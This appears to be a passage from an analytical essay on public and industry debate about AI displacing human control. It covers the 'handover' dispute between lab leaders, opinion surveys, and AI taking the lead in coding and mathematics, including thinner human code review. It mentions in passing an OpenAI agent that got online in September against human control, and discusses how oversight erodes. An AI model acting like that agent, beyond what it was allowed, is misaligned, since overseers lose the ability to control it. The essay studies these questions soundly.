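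Mitchell's remedy is "strategic friction", in which companies deliberately keep people involved at fixed steps. This would slow Hammer Co. down, and the company might lose the customers it was trying to keep unless its competitors had to do the same.

A thought experiment from that month involves no disaster. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian reprint of his column, imagines a red button that would make China the unrivalled superpower. If Americans pressed it, they would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work, but they would barely understand what was happening at the frontier of science or the economy, and could never get control back. Klein thinks AI's optimists are offering much the same bargain, with AI in China's place. The example separates losing control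 from being harmed, which the open letters usually combine. Some of its force may come from national rivalry, since a reader could refuse to press the button out of dislike for a foreign government and still be happy to let software run the power stations.

### The quarrel over a "handover"

By November AI executives were accusing one another of wanting what the public feared. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views and not the company's, Dean Ball of OpenAI imagines a business whose AI systems negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital, so that its managers and owners only slow it down. They therefore have a powerful incentive to stop directing it. If this happened throughout the economy, Ball argues, human primacy would end, and he believes that many people in the industry silently expect it to.

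In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems once they were safe. Supporters compare this to driving less once driverless cars are safer. Mills quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI and predicting that AI systems would lead laboratories and give orders to humans. Altman replied that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society.

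Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will". *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Amodei's reply at length. In it, Amodei says that it is often desirable for AI to do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but that he would leave governing people to democratic processes. He would do so even if AI made faster or better decisions, just as he would reject an efficient autocrat. Weizenbaum had refused to give computers certain decisions on similar grounds.

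Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that the industry finds these two questions increasingly hard to separate. A bank can automate loan decisions, but those decisions also determine whether families can buy homes. A government could automate thousands of such tasks, and voters might end up with little effective control even if every election still took place. Amodei accepted that many cases were hard and wanted limits on how far AI builds its own successors. The phrase about free will was unfair to him, though, because delegating a decision is very different from surrendering free will.

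He also complained that rivals talked about human agency while releasing ever more capable automation, and called this "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Suleyman agreed with him. Mowshowitz's criticism applies to all of them. He argues that the labs know a handover is unpopular but have no better plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and that not building it is the only alternative he knows of that is no worse.

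Governor Wes Moore of Maryland said that in the Book of Genesis, God gives dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded a ban on superintelligence after Wang warned that it was arriving, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### Burnham's line in the sand

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that nations should agree on one principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He was chiefly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four aims for it:

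- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham's claim is about AI directing people, and his talk of a tipping point hints that this could be permanent. He did not predict that people would become obsolete, and said that AI could create good jobs. He also qualified his slogan by quoting a letter in which AISI's officials wrote that they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". He added that it was not "all doom", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

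The first aim is the best of the four because it describes effective control, not just a right to give orders. The principle itself is harder to apply. If humans must always retain control, the OpenAI agent that got online in September had already broken the rule. A workable treaty would need degrees of severity like those Stix and colleagues propose. It would also have to specify which humans must retain control, since a system fully controlled by one company's executives would satisfy the principle as written.

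President Trump also wants a human in control. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His position is a serious obstacle to the compact because the United States belongs to the G20. Timing is also an obstacle, since the summit is in November 2027 and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act.

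Will Marshall's TIME essay, which appeared the next day, makes the claim that AI will direct people on the largest scale, and this could happen even if everybody kept a job. But his phrase "transferred from humans to machines" leaves open who would do the transferring. *AI supremacy* (2026), a Korea Times column published on 4 December, gives one answer, that users do it themselves. The columnist argues that "assistance can quietly evolve into authority" because people lose some independence each time they outsource a judgement.

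### Objections to the debate

Some critics think these warnings draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. The 2023 letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about language models, but the researchers who wrote that paper promptly disowned the letter. They wrote that the harms were real and present, and came from what people and companies do. Bareis and colleagues describe similar complaints that fear of uncontrollable AI diverts money and regulators' attention from problems such as technology monopolies and the policing of vulnerable groups.

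Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS. In three experiments, they showed different headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence that worry about catastrophe doesn't displace readers' worry about immediate harms, though it could still take up legislators' limited time. However, Axios's 2024 report suggests that people who warned of extinction and people who warned of discrimination had both lost influence to those who wanted to build AI faster. The two concerns have also moved closer together. Margaret Mitchell, one of those who disowned the letter in 2023, warned about lost skills in the CBS report.

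Another complaint is that warnings advertise AI by implying that it is powerful enough to end the world. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Companies have also often been prominent in press coverage of AI. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen et al., 2018) analysed 760 articles published by six British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, so the proportions may well have changed.

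It is reasonable to suspect a sales motive when an executive signs a warning and then asks for investment. That suspicion is less plausible for Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and even less plausible for a call for prohibition, which would stop the product. Mills also reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of a handover is feeding a public backlash. A sales motive is a reason to check a claim, but it cannot show that the claim is false.

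A forecast can also discourage people from preventing what it describes, as O'Sullivan's remark about inevitability suggests. Ball's company and Hammer Co. both make each step look unavoidable. In Mowshowitz's post, the writer Ruxandra Teslo reports a feeling of helplessness among people who build AI, some of whom want an outside force to stop them. The open letters mostly don't treat the outcome as inevitable, since asking for a pause or a prohibition would make no sense if it were. Wang also urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable, although he was leading Meta's AI work at the time.

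The most forceful complaint is that "AI will replace us" leaves out the people doing the replacing. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* describes authority as passing from citizens to machines and from public debate to private control. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* more bluntly accuses the AI companies of choosing to make people obsolete when nobody voted for it, and of asking the public how to adjust AI but never whether to build it.

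Some of the letters do name somebody. The 2023 letter objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and the 2026 declaration refers to unaccountable institutions. The less personal version is defensible because competition does constrain people, and the owner of Hammer Co. could not have saved the workers by being nicer. But legislators could change the rules for every hammer company at once, and a handful of AI companies have far more choice than a toolmaker. Of these appeals, the 2025 statement comes closest to meeting Obsolete's objection, because it would make public support a condition of building superintelligence.

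## What surveys find people fear, 2018–2026

Surveys can ask about each fear separately, which open letters rarely do, but somebody first has to work out what the separate fears are. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge did this by examining 300 works about AI, both fiction and non-fiction. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they describe four hopes, each with a matching fear:

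- Ease, a life free of work, goes with obsolescence, the fear of becoming redundant.
- Dominance, the power that AI gives its owners over others, goes with uprising, the fear that AI will turn against them.
- Gratification, in which AI fulfils people's desires, goes with alienation, the fear that people will no longer need one another.
- Immortality, or at least a much longer life, goes with inhumanity, the fear of losing one's identity.

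Each hope turns into its matching fear when people lose control of the machines. A country that controls its robot soldiers has dominance, for example, but it may face an uprising if it loses control of them. The scheme has no obvious place for the kind of direction Wiener feared at the end of his life, in which people do whatever an obedient machine advises.

### A British survey before ChatGPT

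Cave and Dihal then worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC to find out how many people shared these hopes and fears. *Scary Robots* reports their online survey of 1,078 people in the UK, conducted about four years before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents who had heard of AI read one statement for each hope and fear and rated it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). If scores of 1 to 3 count as concern, 51% were concerned about obsolescence and 45% about uprising.

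The obsolescence figure is hard to interpret. The statement was that AI might make people over-reliant on machines and replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising. The researchers admit that including relationships was an oversight, because they had meant obsolescence to be mainly about jobs, and relationships belonged under alienation (which also concerned 51%). The statement also combines over-reliance with replacement. Someone worried only about lonely teenagers talking to chatbots could have given it a score of 1.

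The uprising statement said that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". It did not mention a revolt, so the 45% were not necessarily expecting one.

When the statement was that life might get easier because people could ask computers to do more tasks, 29% were excited and 13% were concerned. When it was about machines replacing the need for humans, 8% were excited and 51% were concerned. People seem to dislike the idea of being replaced by computers much more than being assisted by them, even though the computers in both statements might be doing much the same work. This helps explain why companies prefer to sell AI as a copilot.

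About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. "Who is going to ask me?" one of them wrote.

### Reasons in people's own words

Later researchers did ask, and some let people answer in their own words. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, report a survey of 5,023 American adults that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, carried out in June 2025. In it, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked 1,515 of these people for their main reason and sorted the answers into categories, which Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) lists in full:

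- 27% wrote about weaker human abilities and connections, including 22% who thought AI made people dependent, lazy or less inclined to think.
- 17% wrote about human control, including 9% who feared AI taking over and 8% who thought nobody controlled it.
- 9% wrote about job loss.

Only people who rated the risks as high answered this question. As a share of all adults, about 15% volunteered concerns about weaker human abilities and connections, 10% about loss of human control and 5% about jobs. About 5% mentioned AI taking over, the part of the fear that gets the most attention in films.

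The categories are less distinct than the percentages suggest. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* quotes a teacher who wrote of curiosity, creativity and other "human traits that I believe AI is slowly taking over from us". Despite the phrase "taking over", this answer is about human abilities. Pew's example of a worry about control is a man in his sixties who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI. His worry is more about legislators acting too slowly than about AI disobeying people.

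Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports a much larger set of answers, from interviews that its model Claude conducted with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. Claude asked whether AI could develop in a way that went against what the person wanted or valued, and one answer could count under several headings. The most common concern was unreliable output (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and autonomy and agency (21.9%). Loss of thinking skills came to 16.3%, and existential risk, which covers uncontrollable AI as well as extinction, to only 6.7%.

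More than three times as many users worried about losing their autonomy as about a catastrophe, but autonomy is a broad category. It includes AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and companies forcing AI on people who don't want it. One student in Japan felt that Claude was deciding where its part of the work ended and the student's began: "The line isn't something I'm managing". That is a good description of how AI can direct a person without rebelling or giving orders.

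These interviews probably understate the fear of catastrophe. The interviewer asked about hopes first, and someone who has just described wanting more time with family may then think of losing control of their day rather than of human extinction. The interviewees all used Claude, so the sample leaves out people who avoid AI because it frightens them. Anthropic also sells AI, and it used its own product to conduct the interviews and classify the answers. The company did publish some unflattering results, including complaints about unreliability, but a study by outside researchers with a different sample would provide better evidence.

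### Lists and rating scales

Anthropic (2026) also paid the polling firm YouGov to survey the general public, which avoids the problem of interviewing only Anthropic's customers. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them and rated how worried they were. Job loss was the most common worry, with 64% at least somewhat worried about it. The figure was 56% for cognitive dependency, in which people become unable to think for themselves, and 52% for misinformation.

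AI "going rogue" ranked below criminal use, surveillance and terrorism. Every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of the respondents, but only the top three worried a majority, so between 25% and 50% were worried about rogue AI. That is several times the 6.7% of Claude users who raised existential risk unprompted. The two groups differ, but much of the gap is probably due to how the question was asked, because it is easier to tick a worry on a list than to think of it.

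Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a small study by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, in which 403 people in the United States rated 16 concerns in October 2025 from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The top three concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Job losses ranked 4th, ceding more and more control to AI ranked 7th, and superintelligence ranked 13th. The study defined superintelligence as AI that far surpasses people and gains the power to shape civilisation.

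The six-place gap between ceding control and superintelligence is weak evidence that people fear one more than the other, because many neighbouring items had overlapping margins of error. The report warns against relying on their exact order. On average, people were at least "somewhat concerned" about everything on the list except the suffering of AI systems. Those who worried about one item also tended to worry about the rest, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A person's rating for superintelligence may therefore partly reflect how worried they are about AI in general.

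The three kinds of question measure different things. An open question shows what comes to mind first. A list shows how many people have at least some worry about each item, and a rating scale shows how strong the worry is on average. Suppose that 90 people out of 100 are extremely worried about scams and somewhat worried about AI taking over, while the other 10 are extremely worried about AI taking over and not at all about scams. Each method gives a different picture:

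- Asked for their main worry, 90% name scams and 10% name a takeover.
- On a list that counts anyone who is at least somewhat worried, a takeover comes first with 100%, and scams have 90%.
- On a scale from 0 to 4, where "somewhat" is 2, scams average 3.6 and a takeover averages 2.2.

The share of people who report a particular fear about AI can depend heavily on how a survey asks. When Pew asked adults how concerned they were that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, 51% said extremely or very concerned. In response to Pew's open question, only about 15% of all adults had volunteered a concern about weaker abilities or connections.

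### Jobs

The gap is even wider for jobs, which few people mentioned in Pew's open answers. In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults directly how AI would affect the number of U.S. jobs over the next 20 years. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% expected fewer, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

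These are forecasts, and people can expect fewer jobs without being very afraid of that. Expecting fewer jobs is also different from expecting that nobody will need people at all. Many respondents may be thinking of other people's jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, found that more workers expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, even though they tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs overall.

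Still, general concern about AI has grown. In June 2026, Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The figure for adults under 30, who had been among the least worried, rose from 31% to 55%. Young adults have also caught up with the middle-aged in expecting job losses.

### Extinction, when pollsters ask about it

In the autumn of 2026 several pollsters asked Americans directly whether AI might wipe out humanity. They got very different answers within a few weeks:

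- In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
- In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

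These results are less contradictory than they look, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. For example, a parent whose child has a 2% chance of a fatal illness will be very concerned. The 73% could therefore include many people who think AI will probably not kill anyone.

It is hard to know how literally to take the 17% of adults in the Politico poll who were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. If that many people believed this, more than about 5% would probably have mentioned AI taking over when Pew asked what made AI risky. But Pew asked 15 months earlier, and a lot happened in between. Warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were also in the news during the Politico poll, so some respondents may have been reacting to that news.

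People fear humans misusing AI more than AI acting on its own, and polls agree much better on this. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people using it against others. The ranking in Anthropic's list was similar. The order was the same in a forced choice, separate questions and a long list, so question wording probably doesn't explain it.

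Some people hold several of these fears at once. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks and then brought up the robots in *The Terminator*. The article covers an October survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. These answers are weak evidence of fear, since people can think it important to prevent something they don't expect to happen.

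### Worried about dependence, but not dependent

In its public survey, Anthropic asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of the 56% who worried about cognitive dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of the 44% who did not worry. That means roughly 11% of Americans were worried and expected significant disruption, while roughly 15% expected it but were not worried. More than half of those who already relied on AI this much were therefore unconcerned about becoming dependent on it.

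Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future. That seems right for most people's own lives, but they may also be thinking of others. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. A retired person who doesn't use chatbots can reasonably worry about grandchildren who use one for all their homework.

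There are at least two possible reasons why the people who would miss AI the most worry less. Using it may reassure them, because they discover its limits or find they can still think. Or people who fear dependence may avoid AI and so have little to lose if it disappears. Respondents answered the survey only once, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. Among Americans, 46% of those who used AI at work every day worried about dependency, compared with 62% of those who never used it at work, but this fits either explanation.

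None of this shows that the fear is mistaken, because disruption is a poor measure of lost ability. Losing a spreadsheet program would badly disrupt an accountant's work, but the accountant could still add. A student who had never learned to write an essay might notice no disruption until an exam. People are also not very good at judging whether their own skills have declined, and a company that sells AI has a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation. Experiments that test whether people still check what AI tells them are better evidence on this point than surveys that ask how they would feel.

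The users whom Claude interviewed had seen more of the problem. About 17% raised the loss of thinking skills as a harm, and nearly half of those said they had already seen it happen, to themselves or someone else. Teachers were 2.5 to 3 times more likely than average to report this, presumably because of their students. The interviewees use AI more than the general public does, so their answers may be an early sign of what wider use will bring, or they may only have had more occasion to think about it.

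### Accepting help, refusing direction

Few of these surveys explicitly cover AI directing people, but some of Pew's 2025 questions come close. While 73% of Americans would let AI assist them at least a little with everyday tasks, only 13% thought they would ever trust it to make important decisions for them. 60% said it should play no role at all in decisions about how to govern the country. If an AI program were to decide on their loan application, 57% said they would feel more negative about applying, and 8% more positive.

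People therefore want roughly the arrangement implied by the word "copilot", in which AI assists and humans decide. They are not confident that it will last, since 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control over how it was used. Their resistance may also be softening. The share who said they would never trust AI with important decisions fell from 63% in August 2024 to 54% in June 2025. The share who expected to trust it stayed at 13%, so nearly all of those who changed their answer seem to have moved to "not sure".

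The ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos poll gives the clearest comparison of these fears because it put them on one scale. It found that 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 62% a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 33% a high risk of extinction. The widespread fears are that AI will take people's work and that people will rely on it until they can no longer manage alone. Many people say they fear a machine takeover when a pollster suggests it, but few bring it up themselves. Apart from extinction, pollsters have hardly asked whether people think any of these changes would be permanent, so views on that are much less clear.

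## Programming and mathematics, where AI moved from helping to leading, 2021–2026

In 2021, programmers and mathematicians still had roughly the arrangement with AI that Pew's respondents seemed to want. AI could finish a line of code but did little for research mathematics. Five years later, AI was writing most of the code at some companies and coming up with the main ideas for some famous proofs.

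### From a line of code to a whole task

GitHub Copilot originally worked rather like the word suggestions on a phone. When a programmer began a function, Copilot suggested the next few lines, and the programmer pressed a key to accept them or kept typing. The programmer wrote most of the code and read the rest as it appeared. A colleague usually reviewed all the code before it was added to the product, and managers decided what the product should do.

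After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a programmer could describe a whole function in English and get back the code, but still had to copy it into the project. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, released in 2025, removed that step. They read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and try again if a test fails. The user or a colleague may review the result, but sometimes no one does. People still decide what to build, though often only in outline.

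By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

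Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but differently. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. But people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to stay, so individuals may have changed less than the averages did. The interruption rate is also measured per turn. If experienced users set longer tasks, they could interrupt more turns and still check a smaller share of what Claude does.

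Anthropic's staff intervened less often in late 2025, down from 5.4 to 3.3 times per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the innocent explanation for a falling overrule rate, that the AI has improved, which the imaginary bank couldn't confirm from its own figures.

Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of the stops Anthropic sampled, was to offer the user a choice of approaches. These pauses are a form of oversight, as Anthropic says, but they also give Claude some control over which approaches are considered, because a user who doesn't know the code well enough to propose another can only pick from Claude's list.

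### Twice the output, thinner review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

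Developers chose when to start using AI, so it is hard to say how much of this AI caused. The study's main estimate, a rise of about 46%, compares developers with their own earlier output and allows for anything that affected everybody in the same month. The median code change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so people were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

Human reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

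After the mandate, people commented on a smaller share of pull requests but a larger number, because the total more than tripled. Of every 100 pull requests before the mandate, people commented on about 39, approved 50 without comment and did not review 11. By April 2026, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 before the mandate. People commented on about 65 of these, approved about 146 without comment and did not review 99. The number of changes that no colleague had reviewed therefore rose about ninefold.

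So far this seems to have done little harm. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes. In the week or two after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss serious failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They add that review spreads knowledge of the code as well as catching defects. An engineer who approves a change without reading it closely learns little about it, and may have to repair it in an emergency two years later. Bainbridge's plant operators lost their knowledge in a similar way.

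The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limits on its engineers' use of AI tools. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human held at about 80% for those without signs of AI, and was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people produced it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people running many agents at once, the human review rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

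More code has not meant as much more software. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). One possible explanation is that coding is only part of the work. Suppose it takes 36% of the effort behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of

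1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.3

which is the 30%. No study supplied the 36%, which is just the figure that would reconcile the two results. On the same assumption, releases would rise by only 56% even if coding took no time at all. The rest of the work includes testing, agreeing with colleagues and deciding what is worth building, and people were still doing much of it. Another explanation is that some of the extra code wasn't worth releasing.

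### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics the change came later and happened faster. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is, in effect, the claim that prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with Claude.

Alpöge chose the problem long before Claude existed. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he recalls planning, as a student, to work on it decades later, and learning any tool that might help.

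Alpöge and Claude found the argument together. It builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His account is the only evidence of who did what. He works for the company that sells Claude, but few mathematicians would give away credit for this result if they could honestly keep it.

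Computers did most of the checking. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can verify every logical step. A version in ordinary prose had exceeded 250,000 pages. The program can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The day after publication, the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof. They had used several independent checkers, some written in different programming languages, Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is less circular than it sounds because a language model is statistical, whereas Lean's checker follows fixed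 rules, and a bug in one version of the checker is unlikely to recur in another.

Nobody, including Alpöge, yet understood the whole proof. He conceded that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". By 25 November, however, there was a shorter version of 76,000 lines, which computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed.

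### Other divisions of labour

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. The problem is to find the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, such as towns that need cables. Their method uses no randomness, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had "entirely generated" the main ideas, with minimal intellectual intervention from them. They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying, which is closer to editing than what Alpöge did when he steered Claude to the right setting before it overtook him.

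In July a friend of Alpöge's had asked about the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, and Claude found a counterexample. A counterexample is easier to check than a long proof, because anyone with the formula can do the algebra. It may also be weaker evidence of what AI can do, because there are many formulas to try and machines can try them faster. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg told Mashable that it was exactly what he would expect AI to be able to do, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*.

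People contributed least to a project that began in August, when a team at Anthropic had Claude start translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The humans wrote the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic reports that over the next eleven days, a team of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's work and proved the statements, while people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true, so the project was more an achievement of organisation than of discovery, but it shows that people may need to contribute little beyond the goal.

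### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, objected to AI companies' rush to solve famous problems. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields. They complained that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). Teachers similarly set exercises so that students learn by working through them, not because the teachers need the answers.

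The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of this argument, although its proof came two months later. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true and had written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow from it, so they learned little from the answer alone. In March, Tao had said that people prized such problems partly because a solution would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between old kinds. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof was still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contained such ideas.

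Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections would not hold up over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which people produced without such AI, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He writes that it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof.

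Nguyen is right that understanding can come after a proof, and the much shorter version of Alpöge's proof suggests that it needn't take decades. But Nguyen's reply doesn't establish that people will do the work of explaining proofs. If prizes and publicity go to whoever solves the next problem, fewer people may spend years explaining the last one. The medallists' point also applies less to some results, since an engineer can use a faster way of connecting a network without understanding why it works.

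The dispute over authorship raises a similar question. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, reserves authorship for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Scientific American described an August paper on prime numbers as written by Claude.

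An author gets credit for the ideas and answers for the mistakes. It would be misleading for people to take credit for ideas they didn't have, but Claude can't answer for a mistake in any way that has consequences for it. OpenAI itself withdrew three of the manuscripts it had posted in October after finding a sign error in them. Khanna and his colleagues offer a sensible compromise. They signed the paper, took responsibility for checking it and disclosed where the ideas came from. Someone who signs a paper without being able to check it would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they couldn't have caught. That is less of a danger in mathematics than elsewhere because Lean can check proofs.

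### What people still control

People set the goals in all these cases, but some goals leave more undecided than others. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem leaves no doubt about what would count as success. "Double the number of pull requests" is also precise, but it doesn't specify what the software should do, and a request for a better sign-up page leaves many of the choices to the agent.

AI increasingly generates the options people choose from. It proposed the approaches that Claude Code's users chose between, and the intermediate steps toward Fermat's theorem. A mathematician choosing among several AI-generated arguments still has a role, much as Cramton and Stephen did with their chess engines, but can't easily tell what the AI failed to suggest.

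The two fields differ most in people's ability to overrule the AI. Lean lets people reject an invalid proof even if they could never have followed it, so mathematicians can retain a good deal of effective control without keeping up with the AI. This check doesn't weaken as the AI becomes more capable. Software has no general equivalent, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and nobody can write down in advance everything users will want. Engineers at the company He and colleagues studied kept the formal authority to refuse any change, but no colleague exercised it for about a third of changes.

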